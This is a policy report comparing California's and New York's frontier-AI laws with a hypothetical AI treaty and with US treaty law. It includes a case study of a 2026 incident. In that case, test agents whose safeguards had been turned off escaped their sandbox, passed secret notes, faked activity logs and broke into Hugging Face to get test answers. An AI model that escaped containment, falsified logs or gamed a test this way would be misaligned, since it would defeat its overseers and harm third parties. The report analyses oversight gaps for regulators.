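Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws, which let anyone request government documents. New York's exemption also covers reports that its office has sent to another governmental body. The exemptions would help with a treaty, because companies are likely to write more candidly if competitors cannot request their reports. Officials can still share a report where the law allows it. But federal disclosure law governs any copy a federal agency holds, so a developer might want equivalent protection under federal law before welcoming the transfer.

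The public will receive only a summary of incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised report on incidents for the legislature and the governor every year, starting on 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due a year later. Annual reports come far too late to be used for a 72-hour notice, but other countries could compare the totals with the notices they had received. If California counted six incidents in a year when the United States had given notice of two, the treaty organisation would have grounds to ask about the other four.

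### Accepting a federal rule instead

Both laws have a provision that could connect them to a treaty. It lets the state office designate, by regulation, a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute for the state's own incident-reporting rule. In California's version, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the federal document must set standards substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter and be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require any report to the state. The office must withdraw the designation if the document stops meeting these conditions.

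A developer that wants to use the substitute declares this to the state office. Following the federal rule then satisfies the state's reporting rule, and any breach of the federal rule becomes a breach of state law. A state could therefore enforce a federal document that has no penalties of its own. If a federal agency issued voluntary guidance on reporting within 48 hours and California designated it, the state's attorney general could sue a large developer that had opted in and then missed the deadline.

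New York requires developers to send its office a copy of the report when they send the original to the federal authorities. California does not, so its office could miss incidents that developers report only to the federal authorities.

A federal regulation that carried out the illustrative treaty could use this mechanism. Its reporting deadline would have to be under 72 hours to leave time for the country's own notice, which would make it stricter than either state's deadline. If its definition of an incident were at least as wide as the states' definitions, both states could designate it, and a developer could write a single report for the federal authority. However, neither state has to designate the regulation, and each company can decide whether to opt in. The mechanism also only lets states accept an existing federal rule, and in 2026 the federal government has not made reporting compulsory.

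SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on frontier developers' catastrophic risks. A national authority dealing with California would therefore need to understand only the state's rules, not separate ones for cities such as San Francisco.

### Penalties and access to premises

In both states, the attorney general enforces the main duties by suing the company for a civil penalty. In California, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million for each one. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The March amendment reduced New York's limits from the original law's $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million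 in annual revenue, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's sales.

The penalties cover failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, and making false or misleading statements about risk. They also apply if a large developer does not follow its own published framework, which makes its safety promises enforceable. But each company writes its own promises and can change them if it publishes a justification, so a treaty organisation would find different enforceable standards for two developers in the same city.

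The only sanction New York's office can impose itself is a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it. The office must first give notice and hold a hearing. A company that did not comply for a full year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share of the office's costs.

Neither act makes a violation a crime. If an AI treaty required criminal penalties, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, the United States would need new federal or state offences. The acts also do not authorise the regulators to stop a training run or order a company to withdraw a model.

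The acts also give no power to enter a developer's premises or examine its computers. State attorneys general usually have investigative powers under other laws, such as subpoenas, which compel people to produce documents or give evidence. New York's Department of Financial Services examines banks and insurers, but the RAISE Act does not expressly extend those examinations to AI developers. Such powers might help a state investigate a suspected violation, but they would not by themselves let foreign inspectors into a data centre for a routine visit. Under the present laws, the inspectors would need the developer's consent.

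### How far New York has set up its office

The new office in the Department of Financial Services is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Spangler reported that on 21 September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. As deputy director, he is responsible for carrying out the RAISE Act.

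DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT will receive reports and the new unit will bring cases, but neither has handled a report under the act yet because the duty to report has not begun. Developers will pay DIGIT's costs in shares set by the department, which should make its budget less dependent on the state's finances than an ordinary agency's.

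The state is building technical capacity outside the regulator. On 10 November, Hochul also launched a centre for independent safety testing of frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *New York Launches AI Safety Center Ahead of RAISE Act Deadline* (2026). The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research will be at Binghamton University and will use computing power from Empire AI, a state research initiative, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). Chip Dispatch put the centre's funding at $55 million. The centre's staff could help DIGIT understand a technical report that one compliance lawyer would struggle to interpret alone. However, the RAISE Act doesn't require companies to submit models for testing, so the centre would need a developer's agreement to examine an unreleased one.

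A proposed second version of New York's law, RAISE Act 2.0, would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models and would require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors. It could also limit the computing power companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

### California's plans for auditors and shutdown orders

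California has moved further towards outside inspection, though little of this has been put into practice so far. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, expert bodies that can assess AI models for safety risks and recommend changes. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence.

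On 18 September Governor Newsom followed these with *Executive Order N-9-26*, which was meant to speed up the work. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the application procedures and criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Until then, organisations might not know what they have to do to qualify. A further deadline of 1 December 2027 appears to concern the auditors' registry.

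The order also gave the agency until 16 November to advise on four possible changes to the law: verification organisations working on site in large developers' laboratories, independent checks of the safety documents companies must produce, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and the wider definition of a critical safety incident. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

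*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which the state published on 18 November. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

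The legislature would have to enact these proposals before they bound any company. Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes over, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

If the legislature acts, California could hold powers that the illustrative treaty needs and the federal government lacks. Auditors working inside a laboratory would see far more than a quarterly summary shows. But they would still be private organisations under state law, with no duty to let a treaty inspector join them unless the new law created one. The cap on self-improvement would matter most for a stricter treaty that limited AI development itself, because neither present law would let a state enforce such a limit.

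Illinois may soon join them. Chip Dispatch lists the state's SB 315 alongside the California and New York acts and says it starts in 2027. Each further state law could give the national authority another source of reports, but also another office to persuade and possibly another deadline.

### The two regulators and the illustrative treaty

The comparison below covers only the powers in SB 53 and the RAISE Act as they will stand on 1 January 2027, and leaves out the proposals.

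| Treaty duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Declare developers, models and sites | No register of developers. Companies publish documents on the models they release, but need not list data centres or unreleased models. | A public list of large developers. Companies publish the same documents as in California. DIGIT might be able to require lists of sites by regulation. |
| Notify incidents within 72 hours | Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours in cases of imminent danger. Many escapes that hurt nobody fall outside the definition. The state may tell the federal government but need not. | Developers have 72 hours to report, or 24 hours in cases of imminent danger. The definition is the same as California's. DIGIT may tell other governmental entities but need not. |
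| Admit inspectors | No power of entry, for the state or for anyone it sends. | No power of entry, for the state or for anyone it sends. |
| Punish violations | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only. No criminal offences. | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation, for large developers only. A further $1,000 a day for missing or false disclosure statements. No criminal offences. |

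## How state reporting worked in the 2026 Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California's reporting law, SB 53, had been in force for just over six months, but the state's Office of Emergency Services took the view that it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The public learned of the attack from the two companies. New York's law had not yet taken effect.

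### The attack and its discovery

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, so that the results would show their full ability. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the open internet. One of the two models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also sold commercially. The other, a research prototype that OpenAI kept for internal use, did most of the damage.

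OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. According to its technical report on the incident, agents discovered in May that they could leave notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. By 26 May some had used a flaw in that server to reach the internet, and at about that time an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server, staff found signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, tightened its settings and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July.

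The agents were back on the internet the next day. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Between 10 and 13 July, they used login credentials they had found online and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get deeper into its systems. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later an alert about odd activity on its own network led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July the companies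 found that credentials in the agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the following day.

Two fuller accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported from their findings that about 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI limited their inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A regulator would have wanted to know about both, and about what happened in May. OpenAI conceded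 in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

Two committees of the California Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, whether the state's new reporting portal had received anything. Without answering yes or no, Snow said that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He had already told the committees that the state's knowledge of the recent incidents came from voluntary public disclosure.

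Snow's answer is clearly right for most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI lost control of its models, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody. The same requirement applies to unauthorised access to a model's weights, so that access would not have counted even if the agents had reached the weights while inside OpenAI's network. The attack also did not cause harm from a catastrophic risk. It was the kind of conduct the law describes, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but no published account mentions losses close to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

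The provision on deception is harder to dismiss, because it applies even if nobody is harmed. Mission Local says the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI's report describes a forged administrator token and a malicious file that the agents stored under a trusted file's name. The company could argue that a forged token fools a computer, whereas the law is about deceiving the developer. That argument is weaker for the logs, because staff and monitoring tools rely on them to track what a model has done.

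The statute's exception for evaluations covers only deception, and only if the test was meant to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exception more broadly, reporting that the statute expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym was meant to elicit hacking, such as breaking into a practice target, and not deception, such as an agent falsifying its logs.

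The state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's defence would be strongest on this point. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test and did not attack a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI has also said that the safeguards on its commercial models would have detected the behaviour. However, hundreds of agents cooperated to break into a technology company without instructions to do so, and hid some of their tracks. A model that can do this could presumably do it to a more dangerous target, and OpenAI itself called the incident "unprecedented". A court could reasonably accept or reject the office's reading.

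Snow and Bauer-Kahan did not discuss deception in their exchange. Bauer-Kahan summarised the law as requiring injury or death to 50 people or a billion dollars of damage, and Snow did not correct her, although a single injury is enough where a developer has lost control of a model. John Lindsay, OpenAI's witness, said he could not legally classify the incident until the company had finished its investigation. The developer first decides whether to report, so incidents tend to go unreported when the definition is unclear.

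### The office's defence and its critics

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. At the hearing, Snow said that the office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature on any needed changes. Since the attack, the office had briefed developers on their duties and was writing procedures for responding to serious AI incidents. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom said that the law was designed to be updated as threats evolved.

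The office's position makes some sense, because AI companies suffer phishing attempts and stolen laptops like anyone else, and an emergency agency has no use for a report on each one. But incidents in which a model breaks into somebody else's systems seem to be rare enough that the office could handle reports of them all. Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, told the hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 of its test logs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three such incidents. An outside contractor had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three real organisations.

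Bauer-Kahan said that SB 53 left "gaping holes" in what the state could find out about a serious cyberattack, and that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything the law would produce. She also said it was unclear whether any company was complying with it. Guru asked whether the computing threshold was still in the right place, because one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model. Widening the list of incidents would not address models below that threshold.

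State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, told Mission Local that California could by now have been setting up mandatory audits. Calvin said OpenAI seemed to have carried on with "business as usual" after the early red flags. An auditor might have caught that in June, whereas a better reporting rule would only have told the state about it afterwards, and only if staff recognised what they were looking at. Wiener had been less critical of SB 53 in July, when he told KQED he still considered it strong.

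OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the cost would fall most heavily on OpenAI's smaller competitors, but he thought the protections might still be necessary.

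### What the attorneys general did

States also had other ways to obtain information about the attack. Fifteen Republican attorneys general, from Pennsylvania, Texas, Florida and twelve other states, wrote jointly to OpenAI demanding that it preserve all documents and data related to the attack, protect employees who reported harmful conduct, and stop the testing that had led to the breach until it could show that it could test safely. They relied on consumer protection and data privacy laws, which exist in some form in states that have never legislated on frontier AI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the company had "released" an experimental model, although OpenAI never deliberately let the prototype behind most of the attack out of its research environment. The attorneys general had no filing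 from the company that they could use to check such details.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further. He had opened a formal investigation by early September, and he subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general statutes but not SB 53. The first is the state's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second allows public bodies to seek to end a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with the health, safety or comfort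 of a whole community.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. No court has ruled on any of this. Three further allegations matter for a treaty:

- OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.
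- Its agents gained unauthorised access to, or attacked, other systems, including foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

OpenAI's earlier public statements were milder. In July, the company said its review had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack, only a small number of cases in which models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. In its August report, it called the agents' actions unintended, said they did not affect its customers' data, and described a company-wide response with outside security experts and a long list of new controls. These statements do not answer the allegation about the subpoenas. The two sides may well be counting different things, since "loss of control" could describe both an agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website and one that breaks into a government database.

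Even so, Bonta's office learned more with a subpoena than the Office of Emergency Services did through SB 53, though it took much longer. The subpoena came ten weeks after OpenAI connected the attack to its models, and the figure of 80 became public seven weeks after that. SB 53 allows reports made under the act to be shared with the federal government, but other rules would decide whether Bonta could share what he obtained by subpoena.

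### The attack under four deadlines

The dates of the attack allow a direct comparison of the rules. The comparison here assumes that OpenAI learned at noon on Monday 20 July that its agents had attacked another company, and that New York's law and the illustrative treaty were already in force.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, sets the fourth deadline. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI has signed it. It gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the European Commission's AI Office after learning that its model was involved. The code expressly includes cyberattacks and does not require an injury. OpenAI might argue that it does not cover a prototype the company never sold in Europe, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved in the attack, was on the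 market.

In the last column, the same intrusion has also disrupted a clinic and injured one patient, without putting anybody else in imminent danger.

| Rule | Deadline | The attack as it happened | The attack with one injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative treaty | Noon, Thursday 23 July | The United States must notify the treaty organisation | The same |
| New York | Noon, Thursday 23 July | No report, unless the deception provision applies | Report to DIGIT, which may forward it |
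| EU code of practice | Saturday 25 July | Report to the EU's AI Office | The same |
| California | Tuesday 4 August | No report, unless the deception provision applies | Report to the Office of Emergency Services, which may forward it |

On the Office of Emergency Services' reading, a national authority that relied on state reports would never have learned of the actual attack. If the attack had injured one person, the authority could have had New York's copy by noon on Thursday, when the treaty notice was due, provided DIGIT forwarded it instantly. California's copy could lawfully have reached the state on 4 August. If state officials had then spent three days checking it for trade secrets and security risks, the authority would have received it on 7 August, fifteen days late. They could also have decided not to send it, in which case the authority would have had to find out some other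 way.

In reality it could have found out from OpenAI's website. The company published its statement on 21 July, a day after making the connection and two days before the treaty deadline. Voluntary disclosure was faster than any of the four rules. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and called the FBI, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. A company is under much less pressure to disclose an incident when no victim notices it. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in early September to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website.

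The treaty's deadline might also have passed much earlier, because the notice period starts when control is lost, even if there is no outside victim. An OpenAI team saw agents on the internet without permission in late May, so notice would have been due in the last days of that month. If the break-in that staff found on 5 July counted as a discovery, notice was due on 8 July, two days before the agents began using stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face. If notice had been given then, someone might have asked whether the tests should have restarted.

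Whether those dates count depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. Some staff had seen the agents' messages in May and June, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the messages' significance in early July. A treaty or statute could start the reporting period when any employee responsible for testing or security has reason to believe that a model has escaped. Otherwise, the companies slowest to pass bad news up to their leaders would have the most time to report it. New York's reasonable-belief rule comes closer to this standard than California's rule does.

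### Which failures came from divided authority

The reporting problems came mostly from SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. If Congress had transferred the Office of Emergency Services' role to a federal agency and kept SB 53's exact wording, OpenAI would not have had to report the attack to that agency either, on the same reading of the definition. The EU code uses a different definition, which covers the attack. California could adopt such a definition on its own, as its November recommendations propose.

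OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents a week after it had ended, a delay the states did not cause. All four reporting deadlines start only when the developer notices the incident. Hugging Face noticed first, but SB 53 does not require victims to report attacks, though the company could have used the state's portal, which accepts reports from the public. To speed up notice, a treaty could require national authorities to accept reports from victims and pass them on before anyone knows whose model was responsible.

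Divided authority did less visible harm, partly because the definition ruled out any report that could have stalled between two governments. Snow said his office was in direct contact with the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had spoken to law enforcement and other authorities. Officials can evidently talk to one another when they want to, but they had no rule about who had to tell whom, and by when. That gap would matter more if the companies had not already made the case public, or if California and federal officials were not talking to each other about AI.

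The division was clearer in the investigations. Sixteen attorneys general made demands of one company, in two separate efforts and under different laws, and no single office was responsible for assembling the answers. An advantage was that a state could act without waiting for the federal government. But if the complaint is right about the 80 losses of control, and each would have met the treaty's definition, the United States would have had to send more than 80 notices. The best list of these incidents would have been held by a state prosecutor who had to fight to get it and had no duty to send it to anyone.

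The problem would be most serious with the foreign health databases. A government whose patients' records had been exposed would ask the State Department for an explanation. The United States would be responsible for failing to give notice under the treaty, though not for the break-in. The State Department might not know about the break-in or the missing notice, because neither OpenAI nor California would have had a duty to tell it.

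## Whether a treaty can override state AI law in the United States

A treaty can override state AI law in the United States, but usually only after Congress passes a statute to carry it out. The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land, and state judges must apply them over their own state's constitution and laws. The Constitution also forbids states to make treaties. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Missouri v. Holland (1920)*, the Constitution limits the subjects on which Congress can legislate, but not the subjects of treaties. A treaty can therefore cover AI. It is harder to determine when a treaty becomes law that a court can apply to a company.

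### Four forms of commitment

The effect on state law depends on the form of the commitment and on who approves it.

| Form | Approval | Effect on a conflicting state law |
|---|---|---|
| Self-executing treaty | The President and two-thirds of the senators present | The treaty displaces it |
| Treaty with an implementing statute | The same for the treaty, then an Act of Congress | The statute displaces it |
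| Congressional-executive agreement | The President and an Act of Congress, which needs only ordinary majorities | The Act displaces it |
| Presidential commitment alone | The President | Generally none |

The U.S. Supreme Court explained how to recognise a self-executing treaty in Medellín, the case in which Texas refused to reopen a death sentence. Judges look mainly at the text for signs that the President and the Senate meant the treaty to operate as domestic law. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with judgments of the International Court of Justice. The justices read this as a promise of later action by the political branches. The Charter's remedy for noncompliance is diplomatic, which supported this reading. Medellín's side also could not name any country whose courts treated those judgments as directly binding.

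The illustrative treaty would fail this test because its duties are addressed to "each country" rather than to companies or judges. Negotiators could instead write that every developer must report a loss of control to its national authority within 24 hours, and the Senate could approve the treaty on the understanding that courts would enforce that requirement. The requirement would then override a conflicting state rule without further legislation. But American lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime or spend federal money by itself, so Congress would still have to act before the United States could punish violations or pay for inspections.

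Presidents have used congressional-executive agreements mostly for trade. When Congress approved the current trade agreement with Mexico and Canada in 2020, it provided that only the federal government could ask a court to strike down a state law as inconsistent with the agreement. If Congress approved an AI agreement on the same terms, a developer could not use the agreement to challenge California's SB 53 in court, but the federal government could sue to strike down a state law that put the country in breach.

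A President acting alone has much less power over state law. In Medellín, the U.S. Supreme Court applied Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 framework, under which a President's authority is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. President Bush's memorandum to the state courts fell into the weakest category. The Senate had approved the treaties on the understanding that they would not operate as domestic law, so he could not give them that effect. He could still comply with the treaties by any other constitutional means.

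This limit would apply to the planned alert channel between Washington and Beijing if the channel rested on a presidential promise. The President could order federal agencies to share what they knew, but could not use the promise to shorten California's 15-day deadline or make the state forward its reports.

### The power to legislate under a treaty

Congress also needs a constitutional power to pass any implementing statute. The leading case on whether a treaty can supply that power is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Congress had tried to restrict the hunting of migratory birds in 1913, but two federal trial courts held that it had no power to do so. In 1916 the United States made a treaty with Great Britain, which then handled Canada's foreign relations, to protect birds that crossed the U.S.-Canada border. Congress passed a new statute in 1918 to carry out the treaty,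 and Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing it.

Missouri argued that it owned the wild birds within its borders and that the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government, protected its control over them. The state's lawyers said that if a treaty could bypass that amendment, the President and the Senate could take over state laws on health, elections and internal trade.

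Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for seven of the nine justices, rejected this argument. The Constitution expressly gives the federal government the power to make treaties, so the Tenth Amendment does not reserve that power to the states. If the treaty was valid, the statute was valid too, because Congress may pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out the government's powers. Holmes accepted that treaties could have limits, but this one broke no express prohibition in the Constitution, and it protected a national interest that the states could not protect separately. The Court later made clear that a treaty cannot take away individual constitutional rights such as freedom of speech.

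Much of Holmes's reasoning would carry over to AI. He dismissed Missouri's claim to own the birds partly because they were only passing through the state, and a copied model can also leave California quickly. The federal government's lawyers had reserved the question of game that never left the United States. An opponent of an AI treaty might compare a data centre to such game, since the building stays in place. But the treaty would exist because of what a model inside the building could do to other countries.

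### Carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 is an example of a complete implementing statute. It makes possessing or using a chemical weapon a federal crime, requires companies to report on certain chemicals, and gives international inspectors legal access to private plants, all without depending on a state agency.

*22 USC 6711* makes the State Department the national authority and requires it to coordinate with the Defense, Commerce and Energy Departments and the Attorney General. President Bill Clinton divided up the work in an executive order in June 1999. The Commerce Department writes the rules under which industry declares its chemicals, subject to the State Department's approval. It also obtains and executes warrants to inspect plants covered by those rules, and it can suspend a violator's export privileges. Agencies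 that find a possible chemical weapons offence refer it to the FBI.

So the department that answers to other governments does not run the inspections. The arrangement can still work because one President can settle any dispute between the departments and Congress gave them powers over the companies.

Before an inspection, the government must ask the owner or operator for consent, which under the U.S. Code that person may withhold "for any reason or no reason". The government then needs a warrant from a federal judge. For a routine inspection this is an administrative warrant, which does not require any suspicion of wrongdoing. The judge must issue it promptly if a sworn statement shows, among other things, that:

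- the convention is in force for the United States;
- the site has to report its chemicals and is open to routine inspection;
- the OPCW chose the site by the agreed procedures, which for some plants means a weighted random selection by computer;
- the inspection stays within annual limits, which for most plants are one visit to a site and, for the lower-risk categories, 20 visits in the whole country.

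A challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, needs a criminal search warrant. The government must show probable cause and describe exactly what the inspectors will search. A foreign government's suspicion might be serious without amounting to probable cause in an American court. If a judge refused the warrant for that reason, the refusal could put the United States in breach of the convention.

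Once an inspection is authorised, it is unlawful to refuse entry wilfully or to obstruct the inspectors. However, the President can refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if the inspection might threaten national security. Congress put that exception in American law, but it would not excuse a breach of the treaty. A similar exception would matter even more for AI, since some frontier developers also work for the armed forces.

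An AI statute could copy most of these rules, and random selection would suit declared data centres well, but other provisions would need rewriting. The 1998 act bars inspectors from seeing research, pricing and personnel data unless the convention requires access. At an AI laboratory, inspectors may need to see the research data. The act also forbids sending samples from American plants to foreign laboratories, and Congress would probably want an equivalent ban on taking model weights abroad.

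Trade secrets would be the most expensive problem. Under the U.S. Code, a company can sue the United States if an OPCW inspector discloses its proprietary information, and the government cannot claim immunity. Once the company makes a plausible case, the government must disprove it. The company must give the national authority a year's notice before suing in the federal claims court, and the authority uses that year to seek redress through diplomacy. If the government pays, it must sanction the responsible inspector for at least ten years. Developers would have good reason to demand the same guarantee for model weights that cost billions of dollars to produce, but Congress might hesitate to offer it.

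### The poisoned doorknob

The 1998 act reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bond v. United States*, decided in 2014. In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist from Lansdale, Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic-based compound from her employer, a chemical manufacturer, and bought potassium dichromate on Amazon. Over the following months she spread the chemicals on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times, hoping to give her a rash.

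Haynes could see the chemicals and nearly always avoided them. Her only injury was a slight burn on the thumb, which she rinsed with water. The local police did nothing, but postal inspectors set up cameras and caught Bond at the mailbox. Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with using a chemical weapon.

The prosecutors had a strong case under the wording of the act. It defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, and counts it as a weapon unless the person has it for a peaceful purpose. An appeals court upheld the conviction and held that Congress could pass the act because the act carried out a treaty.

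All nine justices voted to reverse. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, avoided the constitutional question by reading the act narrowly. He reasoned that punishing local assaults is traditionally the states' job, so the Court could "insist on a clear indication that Congress meant to reach purely local crimes", and he found no such indication. On the government's reading, a parent who thought about killing the children's goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon. Pennsylvania already had laws against assault, reckless endangerment and harassment, and the convention left each country to choose between national and local enforcement.

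Justice Antonin Scalia criticized this reasoning, arguing that the act plainly covered Bond and that the majority had made it unintelligible. Opinio Juris' *Silences in the Bond Case* (2014) faulted Roberts for not considering whether a statute that implements a treaty should be read differently from an ordinary one. The omission matters because narrowing an implementing statute may put the country in breach of the treaty, whereas the only risk with an ordinary statute is frustrating Congress's intent.

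### The attack on Missouri v. Holland

Three justices reached the constitutional question. Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, argued that Congress may pass laws to help the President *make* treaties, for example by paying negotiators, but gains no power to carry out a treaty once it exists. Otherwise, he wrote, Congress would always be "one treaty away from acquiring a general police power". He imagined a treaty against polygamy that let Congress rewrite state inheritance law. Rosenkranz (2014), in a paper titled *Bond v. United States*, called Scalia's opinion a masterpiece and agreed that Holland should be overruled.

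Thomas also argued that the treaty power itself covers only dealings with other nations. Scalia joined all of his opinion, and Justice Samuel Alito joined most of it. Alito added, in a short opinion of his own, that treaties must address matters of legitimate international concern. He thought that real chemical weapons met this test but that the chemicals Bond put on a doorknob did not.

A reply published by Just Security objected that Scalia's reading would have "absurd and revolutionary implications" for almost all of Congress's other powers and would put a large part of federal law in doubt. Scalia's reading also conflicts with Neely v. Henkel, a unanimous 1901 decision. *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* responds to the fear of limitless treaties by arguing that, in practice, the Senate takes great care not to accept obligations that intrude on the states'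 traditional authority.

Holland remains the law because the majority in Bond did not revisit it. Thomas and Alito objected to treaties that reach purely domestic matters, but that objection fits an AI treaty poorly, since a model that can break into computers anywhere in the world is not a purely domestic matter. Scalia's objection is more serious because it would apply even to a treaty on nuclear weapons. If the Court adopted it, Congress would have to base every implementing statute on a power other than the treaty power.

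### What the drafter of an AI statute can learn

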